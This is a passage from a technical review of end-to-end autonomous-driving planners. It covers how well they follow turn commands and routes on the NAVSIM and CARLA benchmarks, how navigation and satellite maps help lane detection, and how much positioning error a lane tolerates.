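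The way the network practised recovery probably matters as well. Like its predecessor, TransFuser v6 trains partly on shifted camera and laser views. The supplement limits the sideways shift to half the difference between the width of the narrowest lane and that of the car:

T_max = ½ · (lane width − car width)

The car reaches the line at exactly that distance. The rotation can be up to 15 degrees when the car is centred and shrinks to zero at the largest shift. The limit avoids training scenes in which the car appears to be in the oncoming lane while the recorded path continues as normal. But it also means that the network is trained to stay in its lane and gets almost no training in returning from another one. Steering towards the target point had made up for this. Nguyen reports that cars far off their route often fail to return even when the points clearly mark the way, and suggests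 further training based on the results of the network's own driving.

The trade-off can change. With more training data, radar and retuned control, the final TransFuser v6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and completed 91 per cent of the distance. The retuning included changes to how the software handles target points. For example, if the next point is more than 50 metres away, the software now replaces it with a copy of the current one, because very distant points made the car unstable. The researchers chose these settings on a route in Town06, one of the benchmark's six towns, so the settings might work less well elsewhere.

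The results were less encouraging in Town13, which the researchers kept out of the training data. TransFuser v6 completed 40 per cent of routes averaging 12 kilometres there, compared with 50 per cent for TransFuser++, although v6 committed fewer infractions and had the better overall score. The lower completion is consistent with a weaker pull towards the route, but the two planners also differed in their sensors and training data.

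### Points in the wrong place for a lane change

CARLA computes routes by searching a lane map for the shortest path. The search ignores traffic and the car's speed, so it can place a lane change just before a motorway exit. The planner then receives one target point in the car's current lane and the next in the exit lane, with very little road between them.

Nguyen found that even the improved planners often missed such exits, particularly when they had to cross several lanes. If the car changes lanes early, the test software may record that it has left its lane. If it changes late, it may hit another vehicle. If it misses the exit, the drive ends. Nguyen argues that missing an exit is often the safer choice on a real road, and proposes that the tests penalise the car for leaving its route but then put it back and let it continue.

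In this case every target point is exactly in the centre of a lane, and the road is marked. The car would do better with less precise instructions, such as the stretch of road over which it may change lanes, because it could then choose a gap in the traffic.

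## Turn commands that driving models ignore

A plain turn command would let the car choose its own gap in traffic before a motorway exit, but it only helps if the network uses it. In CARLA, TransFuser steered too readily towards its target points. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes, it receives a turn command instead, and the command hardly affects its score.

### TransFuser with the wrong command

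Hua and colleagues compared TransFuser's official NAVSIM result with five versions that received no command, a random command or the same command in every scene. All scores are out of 100, and every version scored 100 for comfort.

| Command | Combined score | On drivable surface | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 |
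| None | 84.4 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 92.9 | 78.7 |
| Random | 84.7 | 93.4 | 97.8 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Always left | 84.3 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 92.5 | 79.2 |
| Always right | 84.4 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 93.2 | 78.9 |
| Always forward | 84.2 | 93.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 | 78.9 |

The original command has the lowest combined score of the six, but the differences are too small to suggest that correct commands do harm. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) measured 83.4 for the published TransFuser network, already 0.6 below the first row.

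The six versions had identical training settings, which suggests that Hua and colleagues trained a separate network for each row. A network that receives "left" in every training scene can learn nothing from that command. If so, the table shows that a network can reach this score without a command, but it doesn't show that the original network ignores the command it gets.

Finding that out requires changing the command after training. Hua and colleagues did this with the published network in two scenes. At an open junction where the human driver turned right, the network followed neither "go forward" nor "turn left". In a roundabout where the driver went left, the command "turn right" produced a path to the right, against the traffic. With the command set to "unknown", the network did about as well in both scenes as with the correct command. So it could respond to a command, but it didn't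 need one to find the road the recorded driver took.

### A wrong road can still score well

NAVSIM's combined score is

score = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, DAC if it stays on the drivable surface, TTC if it keeps a safe time to collision, and C if it drives comfortably. Only EP, the progress term, is related to the route. Wu and colleagues explain that it measures how far the end of the planned path reaches along the recorded driver's route, and that a path on another road gets partial credit.

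If a car drives safely and comfortably along the correct road and gets 0.8 for progress, its score is (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. If it takes the wrong road just as safely and comfortably and gets 0.3 for progress, it still scores 0.71. With no credit for progress, it would score 0.58. Most NAVSIM scenes also involve driving straight ahead, so a planner rarely faces a turn where it could lose even these points.

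Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception in Plan* that VeteranAD, a camera-based planner, scored 90.2, six points more than TransFuser. In one NAVSIM failure they illustrate, VeteranAD chose the wrong road. They suggest that explicit navigation instructions might fix this, so the planner apparently had none in that test. In a second NAVSIM scene it recognised that it should turn right but planned an imprecise path, and in CARLA it veered off the road during a right turn. A turn command would hardly have helped in those two cases, because the car was already turning in the correct direction.

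### Where the commands come from

Hua and colleagues blame the commands themselves, which a program infers from the next stretch of the recorded path.

This explains the roundabout that the program labelled "turn left" although the car went straight on. If a car entering an American roundabout points 30 degrees to the right of its original direction and the exit on the far side is 30 metres away, that exit lies 15 metres to its left. A rule based on sideways movement will call this a left turn. (The dimensions are only an illustration.)

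The early lane change has a different cause. The driver changes lanes while the junction is still outside the stretch of road that the program examines, so the command remains "go forward". The same command therefore accompanies both leaving the lane and staying in it. A network trained on such examples would learn to rely less on the command and more on the scene and the car's own motion. Hua and colleagues don't count how many commands have either fault, so it's hard to say how much of the problem these faults explain.

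Timing is a further difficulty. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) distinguish instructions given before a manoeuvre from labels written after watching it. They replayed 48 routes through three navigation apps. Google Maps gave its first instruction a median of 25 seconds ahead of the manoeuvre, whereas a NAVSIM path covers only four seconds. If the training command changes only when the recorded path is about to bend, the network gets no practice in waiting and might turn as soon as a real app announces a junction 250 metres away. As the two researchers point out, a network can still learn to respond to labels written afterwards, but this needs to be tested.

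Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if every label were correct. Each recorded scene has only one command, the one the driver carried out. A car slowing down in a left-turn lane will probably turn left, and the network can predict this from the image and the car's speed. The training data never pairs the same scene with the command "go straight", so nothing in training forces the network to use the command.

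### A rough route instead of a command

Hua and colleagues propose a two-part replacement. The first part is a path of points along the road's centreline for the next 40 metres, with "substantial noise" added to imitate errors in satellite positioning. The second is text in the style of a navigation app that gives the current action with its distance and time, the next action, and sometimes a detail such as a left-turn lane.

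With this input, TransFuser's combined score rose from 84.0 to 85.5, and its score for staying on the drivable surface rose from 92.8 to 94.5. The gains are 1.1 and 1.0 points over the version without any command, which is a better baseline because it shows what the network can do from the scene alone.

The group also tried different combinations in its own planner, SNG-VLA, which is based on a language model.

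| Route information | On drivable surface | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 85.9 |
| Turn command | 95.3 | 86.1 |
| Text only | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| 2 points, 20 m apart | 95.1 | 86.4 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart | 96.6 | 87.7 |
| 8 points, 5 m apart | 96.2 | 87.2 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart, and text | 96.5 | 88.2 |

Four path points alone raised the combined score by 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the text alone and 0.2 for the turn command. Hua and colleagues think eight path points did worse because they tied the planner too closely to the path, for example when it had to avoid an obstacle. The half-point difference in score is weak evidence for this, since the table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs.

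Their CARLA results fit that explanation better. On Bench2Drive, SNG-VLA passed 34 per cent of the merging tests, compared with 8 per cent for VAD and 18 per cent for DriveTransformer, another planner. But it passed only 11 per cent of the overtaking tests, compared with 24 per cent for VAD and 35 per cent for DriveTransformer. A planner that follows its route closely might well be less likely to leave it to overtake, though the three networks differ in many other ways.

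Part of the gain on NAVSIM may also come from information a real car wouldn't have, because the estimated duration of each action in the text comes from the recorded driver's future path. The paper doesn't give the size of the noise either, so it's unclear whether the path was as inaccurate as a phone's.

### The same junction with a different command

Wu and colleagues built a test that requires a planner to do more than imitate the recorded driver. For each NAVSIM scene, their program follows the HD map ahead of the car and lists each junction's exits. An exit counts as left or right if it differs from the route's direction by more than 30 degrees, and as straight otherwise. The program keeps a junction if it offers at least two directions and the car can reach it within two seconds. It assumes the car moves at 5 metres per second or faster, so a stationary car must be within 10 metres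 of the junction.

This produced 14,918 scenes with 34,268 possible commands. The researchers reserved 1,512 scenes with 3,531 commands for testing. The program also lays out a new route for each alternative command, so it can score a planner that turns right against a route that also turns right.

The route-compliance metric, NAVI, is 1 if the last point of the planned path lies in a lane of the commanded route, and 0 otherwise. Any lane of the route will do. NAVI is then multiplied by NAVSIM's combined score and averaged over all the commands possible in the scene, which gives the controllability measure:

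CM = (1 / n) · Σ NAVI(c) · score(c)

Here n is the number of possible commands, and c is each command in turn. Suppose a junction allows three commands, and the planner follows two of them with a driving score of 0.9 each but ignores the third. The third command scores 0, even if the planner drives safely down the wrong road, so the planner's controllability is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.60.

Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores thousands of stored paths and picks the best, ended on the commanded route in 69.6 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that it ignored more than 30 per cent of the alternative commands. The true share is probably higher, because the 69.6 per cent also covers the original commands, which made up about 43 per cent of cases (1,512 of 3,531). If Hydra-MDP followed all of those, it missed about 53 per cent of the alternatives.

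### Training on the alternatives

Wu and colleagues then added the training scenes with alternative commands to the usual training data of four planners. No human had driven the alternatives, so the planners were trained to imitate the stored path with the best controllability score. Each cell shows the results before and after this extra training, on the same test scenes.

| Planner | On the commanded route (%) | Driving score | Controllability |
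|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

All four planners followed more commands afterwards but drove worse. For SSR, a camera-based planner, the loss outweighed the gain. TransFuser's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.7 to 88.8, and its score for staying on the drivable surface fell from 91.7 to 88.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of turning. That is plausible, because a planner that used to ignore the command and go straight now has to make the turn. Another possible cause is that the automatically chosen examples were worse than human driving.

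NaviHydra, the group's extension of Hydra-MDP, gained the most. It learns to predict each stored path's NAVI result along with the other scores. In ordinary NAVSIM scenes, a version without the NAVI prediction was on the recorded driver's route 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the full version. With the alternative commands, the figures were 64.8 and 87.6 per cent. The difference barely showed in the ordinary scenes, although the planners in that test also had laser data.

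Martinez-Sanchez and Greer ran a similar test on their own recordings from 117 real intersections. Their driver had received randomly chosen directions, so the road layout didn't reveal the route. They froze the recording 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line and instructed four language-based driving models to make each legal manoeuvre. They measured how much more often a model planned the requested alternative with the instruction than without it.

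After fine-tuning on drives with recorded navigation prompts, the largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, planned the requested turn more often with an instruction than without one, by 31 percentage points at 15 metres and 18 points at 5 metres. Fine-tuning also reduced the four models' path errors on drives with a human passenger's instructions by 23 to 59 per cent, but the instructions themselves had inconsistent effects. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the driver's path without becoming equally good at following directions.

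### Instructions in ordinary language

Another model in that test, Qwen-Drive, followed alternative manoeuvres more reliably when given a discrete command than when given a sentence. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in closed-loop tests of SimLingo, a language-based planner. They built 210 CARLA routes with no traffic and only green lights, so the car never had a good reason to disregard an instruction. Their software can also create several routes from the same starting point that differ only in the instruction.

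SimLingo followed 74 per cent of the instructions when they were given as commands and 52 per cent when they were given as sentences. It completed no lane changes when instructed in sentences, although its developers had reported an 83 per cent success rate for lane changes in an open-loop test. SafeDriveVLA, Xie and colleagues' planner, followed 83 per cent of the instructions given as sentences. Its rate was 64 per cent for lane changes to the left and 72 per cent for those to the right.

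The scoring is strict in that after one failure, all the remaining steering instructions on that route also count as failed. But it is lenient about turns, which count as correct if the car ends up within 15 metres of the right place, even if it is on the wrong side of the yellow line.

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) ran two language-based planners, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on the same CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic and random seed, changing only the text of the instructions. Some versions were paraphrases, some were vague, some had typing errors, and some contradicted the route. The table gives the driving scores.

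| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full set | BEVDriver, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Unlike TransFuser on NAVSIM, these planners clearly depend on their instructions. On the short routes, misleading instructions cut both scores almost in half. Some of the vague instructions omitted the direction of the turn, so a human driver would not have known which way to turn either. The drop after paraphrasing is more worrying because the meaning stayed the same.

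The results for the full set are less reliable. Typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points, but when Hamid and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write the faulty instructions, the score fell by 5.0. The paper gives no spread for either result. BEVDriver's infraction penalties also became smaller with vague instructions, but its route completion dropped from 60 to 32 per cent, and a car that leaves its route early has less time to break the rules.

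### Commands that a car shouldn't follow

High compliance with turn commands isn't always desirable. A car halfway through a left turn shouldn't swing right when the command changes, and a car that receives a "turn right" command before a junction should stay on the road until it gets there. Older self-driving systems had a separate program that checked the route against traffic lights and pedestrians. A learned policy has to learn when to follow a command from its training data.

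In a single scene, a planner that ignores a turn command for a good reason looks the same as one that ignores all commands. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the command while keeping the scene fixed, and defining the correct response for each case. The planner should follow a command it can carry out within about two seconds, wait if the turn is further ahead, reject the command if there is no such road or the car has passed the decision point, and finish a sideways manoeuvre it has already begun.

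The study tested 23 planners on 9,561 combinations of scene and command from NAVSIM. A planner succeeds in the "follow" scenes only if its paths for the original and alternative commands are both correct, visibly different from each other, safe and on the permitted road. The "hold back" column below averages the success rates for waiting and for the two kinds of rejection.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Follow (%) | Hold back (%) |
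|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | 94.5 | 0.6 | 57.4 |
| DrivoR | 94.0 | 19.8 | 61.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 3.3 | 65.4 |
| TransFuser | 83.4 | 13.8 | 53.0 |
| StateMLP | 65.5 | 15.6 | 8.7 |

CLOVER has the highest NAVSIM score of these five planners, but it followed the new command in only 2 of 334 scenes. Its 57 per cent score for holding back is poor evidence of good judgement, because a planner that hardly responds to commands will seldom follow a bad one. StateMLP, a simple network, followed slightly more commands than TransFuser but rarely held back when it should have. The highest following rate among all 23 planners was 22.46 per cent.

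TransFuser's 13.8 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 67.5 per cent that Wu and colleagues measured, because their figure includes the original commands and is based only on where the path ends. The lane-change results in *PlanContext* are even lower, at 0.15 per cent for TransFuser, probably partly because NAVSIM's commands don't distinguish a turn from a lane change. Li and colleagues had three people check 11,500 of the automatic verdicts, and the reviewers disagreed with about 0.7 per cent.

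The Berkeley planner, which left its route beside the yellow line, would need the same kind of test. It received only one route in that scene, so the failure alone can't show whether the planner used the route but gave the line more weight, or would have driven the same path with any route. None of the tests in this section compares marked with unmarked roads.

Xie and colleagues use separate sets of routes to test whether models follow safe instructions and how they handle dangerous ones. On 150 routes, they gave instructions that would be harmless elsewhere but were dangerous in that scene. SimLingo had 66 collisions on these routes. When set to prioritise instructions, it followed 56 per cent of the safe instructions instead of 52, but its collisions on the dangerous routes rose to 166. Four other language-based planners used commands they should have disregarded. Their NAVSIM scores were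 6 to 18 points lower when the original commands were replaced with ones that would have led to a collision or off the road.

SafeDriveVLA decides whether to obey a command in a separate step, before it plans a path. Each recorded moment in its training data is labeled by whether the expert carried out the command at once, carried it out while yielding to others, or overrode it. During driving, a second network predicts how the scene would develop over the next 2.5 seconds if the car simply obeyed. The planner then chooses one of the three responses and plans its path accordingly.

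| Version | Safe instructions followed (%) | Driving score with unsafe instructions | Collisions with unsafe instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 55.1 | 79.2 | 46 |
| Three responses | 59.8 | 87.3 | 40 |
| Three responses and prediction | 83.0 | 85.9 | 38 |

The three responses mainly made the planner more cautious, which helped with unsafe instructions but did little for safe ones. With the prediction added, the planner followed far more safe instructions and drove about as well as before when instructions were unsafe. The middle version would have looked best if judged only by its driving score with unsafe instructions, but it failed to carry out two in five safe ones.

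## What an ordinary navigation map adds to the cameras

An ordinary navigation map shows the layout of a junction, which a turn command does not. Such maps are widely available, and phones already use them to plan routes. The maps are much less precise than the lane-centre points in CARLA, so they help with some driving tasks and not with others.

### A route on a phone screen

In 2018, Hecker and colleagues tested whether a planned route helps a network that already has cameras. They recorded 60 hours of driving in and around Swiss cities. They planned each route before setting off, and a passenger made sure the driver followed it. The network trained on 24 of the 30 drives and then predicted the driver's steering and speed on the other six.

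In an earlier comparison, a network without images predicted the next 0.3 seconds quite well from the car's past steering and speed, because a driver who is turning right will usually still be turning right a moment later. Hecker and colleagues therefore removed past steering and speed from the inputs, so the network had to rely on the cameras and the route. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. "Slow" means the human drove at 30 km/h or less.

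| Cameras | Route | Steering, all | Steering, slow | Speed, all | Speed, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | none | 0.967 | 4.053 | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| Front | TomTom screen | 0.808 | 3.357 | 0.176 | 0.268 |
| Front | OpenStreetMap points | 0.981 | 4.087 | 0.212 | 0.165 |
| All round | none | 0.927 | 3.870 | 0.257 | 0.114 |
| All round | TomTom screen | 0.799 | 3.214 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| All round | OpenStreetMap points | 0.940 | 3.917 | 0.228 | 0.125 |

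The TomTom screen reduced the steering error by 16 per cent with the front camera and 14 per cent with the all-round cameras. Hecker and colleagues conclude that the route helps most when the car is turning. The absolute reduction was indeed four to five times as large in slow driving, but so were the errors without the screen, and the relative reduction was only slightly larger, at 17 per cent. The screen also made speed predictions worse in slow driving.

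In one of their examples, the network without a route predicted a turn in the opposite direction to the driver's. The researchers point out that such a turn can be safe and still lead to the wrong destination. A route can correct this kind of error. The test was open-loop, meaning the network's predictions didn't steer the car, so it doesn't show whether the network would have kept the car in its lane.

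The OpenStreetMap points didn't help, although they described the same routes. Hecker and colleagues think this is partly because TomTom's software matches the car's recent path to a road before it draws the map, while their network received the coordinates with little processing. Unlike a list of points, the TomTom screen also shows the other roads at a junction and distinguishes a motorway exit from a slight bend.

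The TomTom recording could be out of sync with the cameras by up to half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Hecker and colleagues considered this acceptable because the route only had to give an overall direction. An input with that much delay would be of little use for holding a lane.

Their routes existed before the drives, which isn't always true in newer tests. *AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, describes a planner that receives an HD map and a lane-by-lane route. The group made the route by fitting the car's whole recorded path to the map, so the route already contains the driver's later choices. The group therefore doesn't credit the route with any gain in accuracy.

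### From several steering angles to one

Amini, Rosman and colleagues (2018), in *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization*, separated the effect of a road map from that of the route drawn on it. Their network receives images from three forward-facing cameras and a small picture of the surrounding roads from OpenStreetMap. From these it predicts how likely each steering command is, as a sum of up to three bell curves:

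P(θ) = Σ φᵢ · N(θ; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Here θ is the curvature of the car's path, each μᵢ is one possible curvature, σᵢ is the spread around it, and φᵢ is its weight. On a straight road, one possible curvature is enough. In an invented example, the network at a junction gives a weight of 0.5 to going straight (curvature 0), 0.3 to a left turn (−0.1) and 0.2 to a right turn (0.1). The weighted average is −0.01, a slight drift to the left that follows none of the three roads. A network that has no route and outputs only one curvature can output such an average.

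When the network also receives a copy of the map with the route marked in red, another part of the network outputs a single steering command. The route shows which of the possible turns to take, but the network still needs the cameras to locate the lane.

Amini and colleagues trained the network on 25 kilometres of suburban driving and tested it on other roads. They also ran it in a real car on an unfamiliar one-kilometre track with nine intersections. The paper gives no count of human takeovers or lane departures on that track.

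### Correcting the car's position from the view ahead

To cut out the right piece of the map, the system first needs an estimate of the car's position and heading. Amini and colleagues use the same network to improve that estimate:

1. Take several positions and headings that the car might have, each with a starting probability.
2. Draw a possible steering command.
3. For each position, compute how likely that command is, given the camera images and the map at that position.
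4. Divide each result by the average over all positions and multiply it by the position's starting probability.
5. Repeat this for many steering commands and average the results.

Suppose the car is equally likely to be just before a junction or on a straight stretch. A sharp left turn has a likelihood of 0.3 just before the junction and 0.1 on the straight stretch, so the average is 0.2. If the car turns sharply left, the probability of the junction position rises to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75, and that of the straight stretch falls to 0.25.

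This worked best in the last 20 metres or so before an intersection. The method reduced uncertainty in the heading from 0.8 radians (about 45 degrees) to 0.6 radians. Overall uncertainty, a logarithmic measure that covers both position and heading, fell by an average of 0.31 nats. The drop in heading uncertainty alone would account for ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 nats, so if both figures come from the same tests, the position estimate improved very little.

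On straight roads, the method still corrected the heading but did poorly on position, because the view looks much the same a few metres further on. The correction therefore helps least in places such as long unmarked roads.

Matching a laser scan to the map doesn't locate a car to within a lane either. Ninan and Rathinam (2022), in *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps*, used this approach on rural roads and located the car with a mean accuracy of 6.5 metres. That is usually enough to identify a country road, but it is nearly twice the width of a lane.

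*Towards navigation without precise localization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a system designed to tolerate position errors. Its network combines sensor data with a public navigation map and a position of GPS-level accuracy to generate a path in the camera's view that leads towards the destination. The system then adds laser data and passes the result to a planner. The map only has to indicate the direction, because the network uses the sensor data to place the path on the road. The researchers report that their car was robust to position errors on a university campus.

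### Lanes that the cameras can barely see

Newer work uses navigation maps, often called standard-definition or SD maps, to help networks detect lanes. In *NavMapFusion*, Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car. It starts with random lines and refines them using the camera images and the road lines from OpenStreetMap. Each layer takes in the map first and the camera features second, so the cameras can correct the rough layout.

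The table shows average precision without and with the map. This score is higher when the network finds more real lines and draws fewer false ones. The overall score also includes pedestrian crossings.

| Area around the car | Lane dividers | Road boundaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 31.4 → 30.7 | 42.4 → 44.4 | 35.6 → 35.6 |
| 80 × 40 m | 19.5 → 19.8 | 24.3 → 25.7 | 20.9 → 21.9 |
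| 100 × 50 m | 21.6 → 22.8 | 22.2 → 29.0 | 22.4 → 26.6 |
| 120 × 60 m | 7.7 → 14.0 | 10.4 → 17.7 | 11.8 → 18.0 |
| 150 × 75 m | 4.2 → 8.2 | 2.9 → 7.7 | 6.1 → 9.6 |

In the smallest area, the map made no difference to the overall score, and the score for lane dividers fell slightly. In the largest, it raised the overall score by 57 per cent to 9.6, which is still low. A car needs distant lanes to prepare for a bend or a junction, but it stays in its lane mainly by using nearby ones, where the map added nothing. The scoring was also more lenient from 100 metres upwards, where the loosest setting could count a line as correct if it was up to 2 metres from the real one.

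Monninger and colleagues then made the network rely more on the map by randomly blanking the camera features during training. At 100 metres, this raised the overall score from 26.6 to 27.2, but the score for lane dividers fell from 22.8 to 20.7, below the 21.6 the network reached without a map. Relying more on the map helped with crossings but hurt with dividers, which is unsurprising because the map contains roads and not lanes.

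The results are grouped by distance, so they don't show what happens where nearby paint has worn away. A navigation map could still show that the road bends, but it often lacks the information needed to reconstruct the lanes. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that OpenStreetMap records lane widths very inconsistently and proposes using standard widths from road-design manuals where markings are unclear.

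### Help from above in snow and fog

*Driver2Map* (2026) notes that satellite images contain the lane-level detail that navigation maps lack. Images taken on an earlier clear day also aren't obscured by today's snow or fog. *SATMapTR* (2025) tested a lane detector that also used satellite images. MapTRv2, which doesn't use them, lost more than twice as much accuracy as this detector in snow, about three times as much in fog and about four times as much in low light.

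Satellite images have to line up with the road, however. *ReSMap* (2026) reports a test in which each satellite image had a 20 per cent chance of being shifted by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre, rotated, or both. Average precision fell from 47.3 to 43.4, a loss of 8 per cent. If that loss came only from the altered fifth of the images, precision on those images fell by roughly 40 per cent. Using the image from a neighbouring moment to imitate a late position update had a similar effect.

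Most of these studies test only perception. An exception is *PriorEye* (2026), which adds stored visual information about a place to existing planners. On NAVSIM's harder two-stage test, it improved four planners by 1.4 to 31.2 per cent. In one example, a planner with this information drove more slowly before a junction it couldn't yet see. Neither the scores nor this example shows whether the information helps when lane markings are missing.

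### When the map is wrong

Monninger and colleagues also tested how errors in the navigation map affect the network. They had corrected small misalignments between the OpenStreetMap roads and the real ones by hand, and undoing these corrections reduced the overall score only from 26.6 to 26.0. Random position errors with a standard deviation of more than 1 metre did more damage. Training with errors of 1 metre made the network tolerate errors of up to 3 metres without losing accuracy on correct maps.

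*D2HDMap* (2026) found the same result with another kind of stored map. Training with position errors raised average precision by 3.9 points across the noisy conditions and by up to 6.9 points in individual conditions.

A map of the wrong place was worse than no map. When Monninger and colleagues gave their network the map from a different recorded scene, as might happen if the car's position estimate froze, its score fell to 17.8, compared with 22.4 for a comparable network without a map. When they trained the network with wrong maps in 10 per cent of cases, it scored 24.7 with the right map and 24.0 with the wrong one.

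Monninger and colleagues interpret this as high fault tolerance, but the retrained network barely benefited from the map any more. It scored only 0.7 points higher with the right map than with a wrong one. Even with a wrong map, it beat the network without a map, so part of its advantage must come from something other than the map's content. Some of the original gain may also have come from something else.

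The network did worse with a map than without one only when the map lacked more than 70 per cent of the roads. Outdated maps usually have smaller faults, such as one missing road. But this result is an average, and it doesn't show how well the network handles a junction where the map lacks a new road. In a night scene from the paper, the network failed to detect a side road on the left that was missing from OpenStreetMap. Monninger and colleagues give this as an example of overreliance on the map, but the network without a map also missed the road, so darkness may be the better explanation.

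### Turning a road into a lane

A phone route is a list of roads, and the cameras detect lanes but not where they lead. *Online Navigation Refinement* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two with a network, developed at the Chinese map company Amap and Beihang University, that assigns each detected lane to a road on the navigation map. The car can then translate the roads on its route into lanes.

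The network uses the way the roads connect as well as their coordinates. This makes it fairly insensitive to a shifted map, because moving the whole map sideways does not change which roads meet at a junction. With lanes detected by cameras, it scored 45.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and wrong matches. The largest shift reduced this to 41.4, and removing 30 per cent of the map's road segments reduced it to 43.1. In the hardest artificial rain, fog and darkness, it scored between 40.6 and 42.1.

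With perfect lanes in place of detected ones, the score was 78.7, so the detected lanes seem to cause more trouble than the map. Much depends on how far a detected lane may lie from the real one and still count:

| Permitted distance | Score with detected lanes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 6.6 |
| 1.0 m | 45.0 |
| 1.5 m | 68.2 |
| 2.0 m | 72.4 |

The system can often identify the right lane but not locate it precisely enough to steer by. It also can't restore a lane that the cameras missed entirely, because it only sorts the lanes they found.

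### How much error a lane allows

FHWA's *Lane Width* lists lane widths of 3.6 metres for freeways and 2.7 to 3.6 metres for local roads. A centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side in a 3.6-metre lane and 0.4 metres in a 2.7-metre lane.

Suppose the car steers only by its route and follows it perfectly. If the route's sideways error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ, the share of time that the whole car is inside its lane is

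P = 2 · Φ(m / σ) − 1

Here m is the room to spare on each side and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error includes errors in both the map and the car's position.

| Standard deviation | Inside a 3.6 m lane | Inside a 2.7 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 33% | 16% |
| 1.5 m | 43% | 21% |
| 0.5 m | 91% | 58% |
| 0.3 m | 99.5% | 82% |
| 0.15 m | almost 100% | 99% |

A car that stays within its lane 99.5 per cent of the time is still partly outside it for about 17 seconds in every hour. Satellite positioning errors also tend to change slowly, so a car with a 2-metre error might drive on the wrong side of the line for minutes, rather than wander in and out of its lane.

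According to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, phones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. The page doesn't give the share of errors that fall within that radius. If it is 95 per cent, and errors are equally likely in every direction, the sideways error has a standard deviation of 2.0 metres. If it is 68 per cent, the standard deviation is 3.2 metres, and the car would be inside a freeway lane only a fifth of the time.

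Better receivers can locate a car to within a few centimetres, but the map has to be equally accurate. USDOT reports that automated vehicles need map data accurate to 20 centimetres or better. If that is the standard deviation of the map's error, a total error of 0.3 metres leaves √(0.3² − 0.2²), or 0.22 metres, for error in the car's position.

More precise positioning can make a car less likely to stay in its lane when it follows an ordinary map. If the route runs along the middle of a two-lane road with 3.6-metre lanes, it lies 1.8 metres from the lane centre. A car following that route with a random positioning error of 2 metres would be inside its lane 22 per cent of the time. With an error of 0.3 metres, that falls to less than 0.1 per cent, because the car follows the yellow centre line almost exactly.

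The software could shift the route half a lane to the right, but it would need to know the lane width. If it assumed 3.6 metres on a road with 2.7-metre lanes, it would shift the route 0.45 metres too far. The car has only 0.4 metres to spare there, so it would cross the edge of its lane.

### Which tasks survive the error

Choosing a road requires much less precision. GPS World gives a typical accuracy requirement of 5 metres for identifying the road and 1.5 metres for identifying the lane. Errors along the road also matter less than sideways ones. At 100 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in 0.18 seconds, so an error of that size hardly affects when it should prepare for a motorway exit. The cameras still have to find the start of the ramp, because the ramp and the lane next to it are only a few metres apart there.

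A phone-quality position is usually also accurate enough to show which side of a divided road the car is on. Suppose the car is in the lane next to a 10-metre-wide median, with its centre 1.8 metres from the edge of the lane and 6.8 metres from the middle of the median. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, about one reading in 3,000 would fall beyond the middle of the median. Without a median, 18 per cent of readings would fall on the wrong side of the yellow line.

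A car's measured position may not reliably show which of two neighbouring lanes it is in. Inside GNSS reports that the US road-safety agency NHTSA set an accuracy of 1.5 metres for 68 per cent of readings in safety messages between vehicles, and tentatively considered this lane-level. If the sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the measured position of a car in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane would fall in the correct lane only 77 per cent of the time.

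Holding a lane is the most demanding of these tasks, and a car can't do it from an ordinary route alone. On a road without paint, the map can show that a bend is coming or which street to take, but the car has to measure its distance from the kerb, the grass or the edge of the asphalt with its own sensors. If snow covers those too, a car following a phone-quality route can stay on the correct road but still end up in the oncoming lane.

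## Worn lines and work zones on real roads

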